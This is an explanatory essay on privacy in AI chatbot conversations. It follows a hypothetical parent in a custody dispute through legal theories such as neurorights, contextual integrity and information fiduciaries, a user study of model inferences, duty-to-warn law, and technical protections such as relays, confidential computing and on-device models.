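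### The case for new rights

Ienca and Andorno (2017) think the older rights are inadequate and propose four new ones in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. Cognitive liberty would let people refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy would protect information about their minds, mental integrity would protect them from harmful interference with their brains, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of being the same person over time.

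According to *On Neurorights*, the argument that cognitive liberty is a fundamental right dates from the early 2000s. Wrye Sententia, one of its first advocates, called cognitive liberty a "conceptual update" of freedom of thought for a time when technology can monitor and alter the mind. Farahany's version, in her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, combines a right to self-determination over one's mind with updated rights to privacy and freedom of thought. The privacy right could cover moods, which her narrow definition of thought leaves out.

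Ienca and Andorno point out that human rights have usually developed in response to new threats. In the 1990s, for example, advances in genetics led to a right that no older treaty contained, the right not to know one's own genetic information. They accept that interrogation and lie detectors also intrude on the mind, but consider neurotechnology a greater threat because it gives more accurate access to it.

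That argument about access could also justify protecting chats, since Mara's provider has her own account of what she fears and why. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) applies cognitive liberty to chatbots because people confide things to them that they would otherwise write only in a diary. Radsch argues that companies can use this access to influence people and that no clear restrictions stop them. Her claim about restrictions is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act bans some harmful manipulation, but more accurate for the United States.

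### The case against them

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, argues against a different list, from an advocacy group that wanted five new rights, including free will and equal access to mental enhancement. The group's advice apparently influenced Chile's constitutional amendment. Bublitz cares about mental freedom, and Ienca and Andorno rely on his earlier work on cognitive liberty, but he thinks declaring more rights is a poor way to protect mental freedom.

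Human rights are powerful partly because there are few of them, he argues, and governments might take all of them less seriously if every important interest became one. A strong right to mental privacy could also obstruct medical research or keep evidence from a court, and a mistake would be hard to correct because rights limit what elected majorities can do.

Bublitz also thinks a separate right to mental privacy is unnecessary. Courts can apply general rights to technologies that the drafters never imagined, and Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis already included "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" in their 1890 article on privacy. Like Victory, he doubts that brain data differ much from other sensitive records. He thinks the hard questions concern the limits of mental privacy, such as when police may override it, and that declaring a new right does not answer them.

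Ienca and Andorno agree that too many rights would be harmful, and they propose a test. A new right should protect something fundamental, add to existing law, be able to win wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create clear duties. They believe the four rights they propose all pass. Bublitz applies the same criteria to the advocacy group's list and rejects every item. Both lists include mental privacy, but Ienca and Andorno disagree with Bublitz about whether that right would add anything to existing law.

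A better reply to the sceptics is that courts have done very little to develop freedom of thought in the decades they have had. Bublitz himself told Shaheed that it was "the only human right without any real application". Naming a new right could push judges and legislators to act. *Neurorights*, an article about legal reform in Brazil, describes a middle position, in which the proposed rights are existing human rights that scholars have rethought for new conditions.

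The sceptics have the better case on chats. A right limited to neurotechnology would not cover what Mara types. Under a broader right to mental privacy, a court would still have to decide whether typed words are thought or expression, and judges can already decide that under the present treaties. Shaheed's call for official guidance could lead to a statement from the Human Rights Committee on how Article 18 applies to private digital records. That would probably help Mara sooner than a new treaty, since even UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology is voluntary.

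### Whom these rights bind

Human rights treaties bind states, so Mara cannot take her provider to the European Court of Human Rights. She can complain only that a state violated her rights, either through its own officials or by failing to protect her from someone else.

The second kind of complaint can succeed. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer read an engineer's online messages, including some to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him. The European Court ruled against Romania because the Romanian courts had not properly protected his rights under Article 8. If a provider misused Mara's chats in Germany, she would first have to sue it in the German courts. If they failed to protect her, she could bring a complaint against Germany to the European Court. The Court would probably consider private life first, since it has much more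 case law on Article 8 than on freedom of thought.

Companies' responsibilities under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not legally binding. Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine how their products could violate freedom of thought, choose safer designs and publish regular reports. ODIHR wants governments to make human rights impact assessments standard throughout an AI system's life. A user has no claim against a company that ignores such recommendations until a government turns them into law.

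The First and Fifth Amendments also restrict only the government, but California's constitutional right to privacy applies to private parties as well. In 1986, the state's Supreme Court relied on that right when it ruled against the city of Long Beach for making employees take lie detector tests, and described the mind as the quintessential zone of human privacy. Mara could cite that description against her provider or the other parent. But her argument would be weaker because, unlike the city's employees, she volunteered her words.

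## What a provider owes a user beyond the law

California law probably lets Mara's provider save the note that she "may be depressed" without asking her. Unless she objects, the provider may also be able to use it to choose advertisements. Many users would not accept that. Scholars have based a provider's duties beyond the law on the user's consent, on the norms of the setting in which she shared the information, and on the kind of loyalty a doctor or lawyer owes.

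### Consent

On the simplest account, a provider may use information about someone if she has knowingly agreed to that use. This lets people choose differently. One user with bipolar disorder may want her assistant to remember her diagnosis, while another user may want hers to forget a bad month.

Getting users to accept general terms is not enough. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that even clearer privacy policies would rest on the false assumption that people can understand everything relevant when they sign up.

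The provider could instead ask Mara just before saving the note, when she could see the exact words. But "Shall I remember that you may be depressed?" is an upsetting question at 4 a.m., and if the provider asked often, users would start agreeing without reading, as they do with cookie banners. A better default is to save nothing about mental health unless the user asks. Mara also cannot consent for her sister, who may be the one taking the medicine.

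### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy means sharing information according to the norms of the setting it comes from, such as healthcare, work or friendship, rather than keeping it secret. A patient can tell her doctor about her sleep without losing any privacy, but the doctor would violate her privacy by telling her employer.

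Comparing a flow of information with those norms requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as "in confidence" or "with a warrant". Established norms are presumed sound, but a new practice can still be justified. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, would judge it by the interests of the people affected, by values such as autonomy, and by the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves healthcare as a whole, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away.

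Nissenbaum also argues that properly holding some facts does not entitle a company to use whatever it can infer from them. Customers of the American retailer Target knew it had records of their purchases, but the news that it could work out which of them were pregnant was shocking. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy should apply to that inference, and perhaps even to the purchases behind it. Similarly, the norms for health information should apply to Mara's note, even if each of her messages looked like an ordinary question.

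A chat is harder to assign to one setting. People would expect a doctor who suspected depression to write it down, but not a librarian who helped Mara look up a medicine. A general assistant can do both jobs in one evening. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no clear precedent, and says an evaluator can then consider interests, values and purposes directly. That makes the theory easier to apply to chatbots, but people will disagree about what an assistant is for.

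The five-part test also has a gap, because it doesn't consider how information is used. If the provider uses the note first to answer Mara sympathetically and later to choose an advertisement, the information may never leave the company, so the recipient stays the same and only the use changes. Nissenbaum has said she is increasingly persuaded that the theory should include use. With that addition, it would probably allow the provider to use the note in conversations about Mara's health but not for advertising.

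According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, but American state laws still mostly rely on notice and choice.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in the interests of a person who depends on them, as a lawyer must for a client. In a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed applying the idea to online companies.

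*The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) sets out duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Anyone who later receives the data would have to accept the same duties. Balkin also argues that the government should need a warrant to get data from a fiduciary, because users can reasonably expect a fiduciary not to betray them. In written answers to a US Senate committee, Hartzog (2023) applied the three duties to language models and said that lawmakers should demand more of companies the more exposed people are to their systems.

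Confidentiality would stop the provider from passing Mara's note to a data broker. Care would require the provider to consider whether a weak guess was worth saving when it could hurt her in court. Loyalty would forbid using the note to sell her something on the nights she felt worst. But a loyal provider could still keep the note without asking if it honestly believed this helped her, so the theory leaves more to the provider's judgment than consent does. Richards and Hartzog (2022), who support a duty of loyalty, say in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that nobody can judge whether such a duty is a good idea without knowing what it would require.

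Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the fiduciary idea suits companies whose business depends on pervasive surveillance. They also argue that a company cannot easily be loyal to its users when its directors owe duties to shareholders who profit from the users' data. Their larger worry is that lawmakers might stop trying to reduce the companies' power if they believed that new duties had solved the problem. In *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen calls the proposal flawed, "likely beyond repair".

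Balkin replies that the model is consistent with managers' duties to shareholders, although it would force companies to change how they make money. He also says that reformers need competition law as well as this model. The law professor Andrew Tuch adds, in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, that the company would owe duties to users while its directors owed theirs to shareholders. *Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that a duty of this kind already exists in the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

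The replies answer the shareholder objection fairly well, since directors already have to run a company within the law. They answer the objection about the business model less well. Khan and Pozen were writing about companies such as Facebook and Google, and an assistant that people consult about illness and divorce is more like a doctor or lawyer than a social network is. But doctors don't sell advertising based on what their patients say. The duty of loyalty would be easier to keep for a company that earns its money from subscriptions.

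### What 18 users accepted

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Their software took up to 100 recent conversations from each person, and up to four of the user's messages from each conversation. One model extracted facts, then a stronger model drew conclusions the user had not stated and scored how sensitive each conclusion was.

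The software sorted the inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. Participants picked one inference of each kind that stood out to them, and the software added the most sensitive one they had not picked. One person had too few relationship inferences, so there were 215 in all. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and comfort, then discussed and sketched who should have access to them.

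Most were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and average comfort was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, for several reasons:

- **The inference was wrong.** Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the software had treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the user.
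- **It was right but exposing.** Another 15 were accurate and uncomfortable. Such inferences tended to involve emotional matters, identity or unpublished work.
- **It was intrusive and unexpected.** The 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort score of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising.

Participants also saw no good reason for the system to know 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work did not think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

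Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants were more protective of inferences about relationships than about interests.

They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, restrict who could use true ones, and have some expire when a task ended. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with a third party. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject each inference when the system makes it, and showing them the messages it came from. This would help Mara, who could see that the note was based on a question about her sister's medicine. The researchers admit that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

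The 215 ratings came from only 18 people, so they can show what kinds of objection users have but not how common each one is. Even if those people had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with anything from about half to more than nine-tenths of users. They were younger and more familiar with AI than most people, and more private users might have refused to upload their chats. The software also deliberately added sensitive inferences, so the average comfort score does not estimate how comfortable users are with a typical one.

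The questions paired each recipient with one use, so the answers cannot show whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to its use in advertising. The software's inferences may also differ from ChatGPT's. Still, the study is good evidence that a single on-off switch for memory cannot meet all these objections, because some people want false notes corrected, while others don't want advertisers to see even accurate ones.

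### When helping requires an inference

Suppose Mara wrote that her child would be better off without her. To respond properly, the assistant would have to infer that she might be thinking of suicide. OpenAI trains its models to make such inferences. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update made one model better at detecting signs of distress.

Consent is hard to obtain in a crisis, but a user could name someone in advance for the provider to contact. The theory of contextual integrity allows exceptions to confidentiality that serve the setting's purposes, such as reporting an infectious disease to health officials. If the provider were a fiduciary, its duty of care would require it to notice that a user was in danger, and its duty of confidentiality would limit whom it told.

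Therapists have faced this conflict for decades. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the potential victim or calling the police. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 1978, an appeals court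 refused to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient may commit suicide, though therapists must still treat suicidal patients with reasonable care.

Like the psychologist in the Tarasoff case, a provider can be the only one who has seen a threat, as OpenAI may have been before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But it usually knows much less than a therapist, who has training, has met the patient and can question him over several weeks. A reviewer at an AI company has only the text. Therapists also have more options between staying silent and calling the police, such as an extra appointment or hospital admission.

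A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that the duty would discourage people from seeking treatment and so lead to more violence. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this. He compared American states with different rules and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. One study of therapists isn't enough to decide policy for chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

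False alarms make it harder to decide whether to act on a flag. If one flag in nine is right, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the good done in one real case outweighs the harm done in eight mistaken ones, plus the harm to people who stop confiding. A police visit might be justified on those terms when a user has threatened a named person, but it rarely would be when she has only described a low mood.

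Companies may give too little weight to the people they deter from confiding in an assistant. After a killing, investigators can find the chat that nobody reported, and the company gets the blame. Someone who decides not to tell an assistant about her violent thoughts leaves no log, so nobody can count how many people do this. Providers could deter fewer people by explaining the limits of confidentiality early and in plain words, as therapists commonly do, instead of leaving them in the terms of service.

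None of this justifies Mara's note. An assistant can respond to distress without saving a conclusion about it for later conversations. If a provider needs a limited safety record to spot dangers that build over weeks, it could delete that record after a short time and keep it out of memory and advertising.

### What developers promise, and who can check

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". Its detailed privacy rule is mainly about requests for private information about other people. The rule would be more relevant to the other parent asking ChatGPT to find Mara's medical history than to ChatGPT drawing its own conclusions about her.

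Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more general. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude not to help businesses collect users' data illegally. Both companies' rules largely leave the model to judge when an inference about the user is appropriate.

OpenAI's promise not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users is more specific. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI added the promise to its main privacy policy around May 2, 2026. The promise conflicts somewhat with training models to detect distress. OpenAI could answer that distress is a passing state, not a characteristic, or that it detects distress for safety, but an ordinary reader would probably not expect either exception.

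OpenAI's rules for its models also come close to a duty of loyalty. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment covers what the model writes but not the advertisement below it. OpenAI says the rules describe the model and not the whole product, which includes memory and monitoring. A model could therefore follow them fully inside a product that saved notes Mara never wanted. OpenAI also says its current models do not fully follow the rules, partly because training cannot cover every situation.

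| Commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The wording of a policy | Anyone can compare dated copies |
| How a model answers | Anyone can test it, including with scenarios OpenAI has published, but hidden instructions or memory may change its answers |
| What memory saves | Users can read their saved notes, and researchers can study donated histories |
| Which chats influence advertisements | Researchers can look for patterns using test accounts, but cannot see how the system chose an ad |
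| Who reads flagged chats, and what safety scores exist | Very little without an audit, a regulator or a court order |

It matters whether a provider's promises can be checked. Dash and colleagues were able to challenge OpenAI's statement about health details in memory only because users could export their data. A provider could make its other promises as easy to test by letting independent auditors examine how it selects advertisements and by telling each user when and why a person opened one of their chats.

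## What technical measures protect, and against whom

If a provider could not read Mara's chats, she would not have to rely on its promises about who reads them. A few systems now come close to this, and she can also take simpler steps herself, such as using temporary chats or leaving out details. Each measure protects her from some of four parties (the provider, the state, an opponent in a lawsuit and outsiders), but it usually makes the assistant less useful.

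### Temporary chats and switched-off memory

Using temporary chats or turning off memory leaves less in Mara's account. Anyone who opens it, such as a relative with her tablet or a police officer she has allowed to look at her phone, would find less. The other parent's lawyer would also get less, because Mara cannot export a chat that is no longer in her account.

Neither protects much against the provider. Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that the provider still receives a temporary chat as readable text, can run safety checks on it, and may have to hand over its copy while it still has one. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats also covered temporary chats, as Axios reported.

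The main drawback of temporary chats is that Mara would have to explain the custody dispute again in each one. If she only turns memory off, both she and the provider keep her old chats.

### Rewriting a prompt before sending it

Mara could also remove or blur revealing details before she sends a message. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. They showed 240 American adults short, computer-generated comments, each revealing one of eight attributes, such as the writer's age, income or occupation. Participants first judged which attributes a language model could infer. They spotted the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

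The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same task and also ran the comments through Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and replaces it with a placeholder or makes it more general.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 27.6% |
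| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using more general words | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Across all comments, its success rates were about 19% and 9%. Its developers built it to catch stated facts such as names, so it often missed indirect clues. When it changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married.

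Participants usually paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for using more general terms and 71% for adding ambiguity, though the last figure comes from only 14 rewrites. These percentages are useful only for comparing the strategies, because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites for the sample.

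Mara's task would be harder in one respect, because nobody would tell her which attribute to hide. She needs to name the medicine to get a useful answer about its side effects, but she can more easily leave out details the answer doesn't depend on, such as her child's name and the hearing date. Leaving them out gives some protection against all four parties, because none of them can get from the log what she never typed. Asking ChatGPT to do the rewriting wouldn't protect these details, since she would first have to send it the original.

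### Hiding who is asking

In Oblivious HTTP, the user's device encrypts each request and sends it through a relay, a server run by a separate company. The relay company learns the user's internet address but can't read the request, which it forwards without the address for the provider to decrypt. Neither company can link the address to the request's contents unless they cooperate.

Hiding Mara's identity from the service makes it harder for a provider to build a profile of her, or for police to get from a prompt to her name. It fails if she signs in to a service that links the chat to her account, or if what she writes identifies her. It also doesn't protect a copy on her phone. The drawback is that a service can't easily keep her history if it doesn't know who she is.

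The security company Trail of Bits lists two relay weaknesses in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), where a change of encryption keys could have helped identify users. Auditors found a timing flaw in Google's version that could in theory do the same, although OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* reports that heavy traffic from other users reduces the risk.

Encrypted traffic between a user and a provider can also reveal a conversation's topic. Assistants usually send a reply in small pieces, and the size and timing of the encrypted pieces vary with the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models and showed that someone who recorded this pattern could often tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic without decrypting it. They report that the method stayed precise even when other conversations outnumbered those on the topic by 10,000 to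 one, so it would produce far fewer false alarms than the depression detectors.

To infer the topics of encrypted chats from their metadata, an observer would have to be somewhere along the connection, such as at the internet provider or on the same wifi network. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have added defenses, and that nobody is known to have used the attack outside research. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* notes that possible defenses include padding the pieces of a response with extra data and sending several words at once.

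### Confidential computing, step by step

While an ordinary chatbot's model works on a prompt, the prompt sits in the server's memory as readable text (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing instead processes the prompt inside sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment). This hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never has, so the company's administrators cannot read that memory.

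Meta announced a consumer chatbot of this kind, Incognito Chat, in May 2026. Based on Christakis and Swire's account, this is what would happen if Mara used it:

1. Her phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly.
2. The sealed hardware sends back a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. This step is called remote attestation.
3. Her phone compares the statement with a public log of approved software. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
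4. If they match, her phone encrypts her message with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed hardware.
5. The hardware decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the hardware encrypts the reply before sending it.
6. The hardware erases the data from its memory and stores no log.

Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the system keeps no user data after answering, gives staff no special access while it is running, and lets outside researchers inspect its software. It also aims to prevent attackers from singling out a particular user. In 2026, Apple extended the system from its own data centers to Google's, where it uses NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware used. For the most sensitive components, security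 systems from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

Smaller companies can offer confidential computing too. In October 2026, the browser company Brave added it to its assistant, Leo, for one openly available model, according to *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (K, 2026). In November, OpenAI began testing its own version with only a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

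*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that the sealed hardware slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one hardly at all. Users lose more in features than in speed, because Incognito Chat handles only text and forgets each conversation when they leave it.

In principle, a model could compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, which would remove the need for sealed hardware. *OTRO* (2026) describes this as too slow for conversation. The company Belfort offers a research preview that runs a small Llama model this way, but tells users not to submit real sensitive data.

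### What users still have to trust

When two people exchange encrypted messages, only their devices hold the keys. In confidential computing, a machine in the provider's building holds one set of keys. Mara would have to trust the chip makers, the software, the relay company and whoever has physical access to the server. She could not check most of this herself, so she would depend on auditors.

Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the company describes several that would have made the attestation worthless:

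- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had recorded which software it was running. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server.
- The attestation had no proof that it was recent. An attacker who broke into one server could have reused its attestation indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

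Meta fixed the serious problems before launch and left eight minor ones. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, a second company, NCC Group, found 21 more in a separate audit. These reviews date from 2025, when the system summarized WhatsApp messages, so they are weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, which came later. They are still stronger evidence than a company's unaudited promise, because outsiders found flaws and Meta had to fix or answer for them in public.

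Incognito Chat had other weaknesses at launch. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, notes that Meta did not yet encrypt the memory of the graphics processors that run the model, or the connections between them. Meta had also not given outside researchers all the access it had promised.

Sealed hardware mainly protects against attacks by other software, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, so someone with physical access to the machine may get around it by tampering. Critics such as dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, argue that this makes the protection shaky against a company as powerful as Meta, which runs the servers.

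That is a good reason not to treat these systems as unbreakable. But to read Mara's chats, Meta would have to attack its own hardware or find a flaw that auditors had missed. Meta (2025) says any attempt to change the guarantee must either stop the system or be publicly discoverable. With an ordinary chatbot, an employee with the right access could open the log. The other parent's lawyer has no realistic way to attack a sealed server, though an intelligence agency might have one.

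### What encryption cannot do

The model must still process Mara's words inside the sealed hardware. It can infer that she is unhappy, and that inference can affect its advice even though no person sees it. Barczentewicz describes how a company could one day send advertisements into the sealed server, match them with the conversation, and release only total counts. The company would learn nothing about Mara, but she could still see an advertisement chosen because she was distressed.

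Memory is also a problem, because an assistant that remembers Mara next week must keep a record somewhere. Meta avoided this by leaving memory out of Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire suggest that users could store the history on their own devices instead, but then someone who searched a user's device could find it.

Web searches also send information outside the sealed hardware. Meta says it does not link these searches to the user's identity, and users can turn them off.

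### A model on the user's own device

Mara could instead download a model and run it on her own phone or laptop. Her device would do all the calculations, so she could get answers without an internet connection. No company would receive her prompts, so neither the police nor the other parent could get them from a provider. dkg considers processing on the device the baseline for anyone who wants AI in private messages. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) also finds it less worrying than processing on a server.

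The strongest models need far more computing power than a phone has, so a phone has to run a smaller model, which is more likely to make mistakes, for example about a medicine. It may also be slow and drain the battery.

Local processing doesn't protect conversations from someone who gets into the device, as agents did in Heppner's case. The app may save every conversation, and an automatic backup may copy them to a cloud service. Some assistants, such as Apple's, answer some requests on the device and send harder ones to the company's servers, so a user who wants only local processing has to check which model is answering.

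### The conflict with abuse detection

A provider that cannot read conversations cannot review them for danger. Meta still runs safety software inside the sealed hardware. Christakis and Swire explain that the software can refuse a request, direct someone to a crisis service, or temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around the rules. But Meta's staff never see the exchange, so they cannot report it to the police. If Darren Zhou had described his plans to such a system, it might have refused to help him, but nobody could have alerted the FBI. The system would also have retained nothing between sessions, although his messages went on for months.

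In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device and to detect safety problems automatically. Only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the announcement.

Barczentewicz argues that any such exception undermines the promise. Once a flagged chat leaves the sealed hardware, the company holds readable text that a court can demand or a thief can steal. Users also cannot know what will trigger a flag, because the software reacts to phrasing and context and changes with updates. An honest question about a medicine could trigger one.

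OpenAI's system for business customers would not solve this for consumers. If OpenAI learned only that an unnamed consumer's chat contained a severe threat, it could not tell whether the person was planning to carry it out or writing a crime novel.

Christakis and Swire think the claim that encryption leaves investigators blind is weaker than it sounds. Police would still have other evidence, such as location records, cloud backups and the suspect's phone. This argument is strong when police already have a suspect, but weaker when a chat would have been the first warning.

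Sealed chats also make it harder to hold the provider responsible. Many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the company knew, and a company that cannot read a chat can say it knew nothing. A family suing over a suicide might find no log. Christakis and Swire suggest judging such a company by how it designed the model's refusals and safety checks, since nobody can review individual conversations afterward.

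The case for sealed chats seems strongest for questions about health and relationships, where many people need privacy and few could use the answers to cause serious harm. It is weaker for the most capable models, which could help with a cyberattack spread over many innocent-looking requests. A provider could therefore offer sealed chats with a model that refuses such work and monitor its most powerful systems more closely, though it would still miss some threats of violence in sealed chats.

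### The measures compared

| Measure | Provider | State | Litigation opponent | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats, memory off | Little protection, since it still receives the text | Helps in a phone search, but a warrant can reach the provider's copy | Leaves less to hand over | Helps against someone with the phone or password |
| Rewriting prompts | Hides only what the user leaves out | Same | Same | Same |
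| Relay that hides identity | Hides the name but not the words | Makes it harder to link a prompt to a person | Little, since the lawyer can ask the user | Helps if someone steals the provider's logs |
| Confidential computing with no stored logs | Strong, if the hardware and software work | Strong against demands to the provider, but not against a phone search | No log to obtain from the provider | Strong against theft from the server, but not from the phone |
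| Model on the user's device | Complete, if nothing leaves the device | No provider to ask, but police can search the device | User may have to hand over saved chats | Depends on how secure the device is |

None of these measures stops the other parent's lawyer from asking Mara under oath what she told an assistant. They also can't remove chats that someone has already copied.

### A set-up for Mara

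Mara should speak to her lawyer before changing anything, because she may have a duty to preserve evidence for the custody case. If the lawyer agrees, she could divide her conversations:

- **Everyday questions.** She could keep using her present account for recipes and similar tasks, with memory and training turned off.
- **Sleep and medicine.** A sealed chat such as Incognito Chat is the best choice if it is available to her. It can use a larger model than her phone can run, which matters for questions about side effects. She should leave out names and dates and turn off web search unless she needs it.
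- **Writing about her feelings.** A model on her own device is enough for this, because she needs a place to think more than she needs expert answers.
- **The custody case.** She should ask her lawyer whether to use an assistant at all, and which one.

She also needs a strong passcode and should check whether her phone backs up her chats. If her lawyer tells her to preserve new conversations about her health, she could use the model on her device and save the history there. No AI company would have a copy, although the other parent might still obtain one through the court. In Germany, where the other parent could not demand her chats through discovery, disappearing chats would carry less legal risk.
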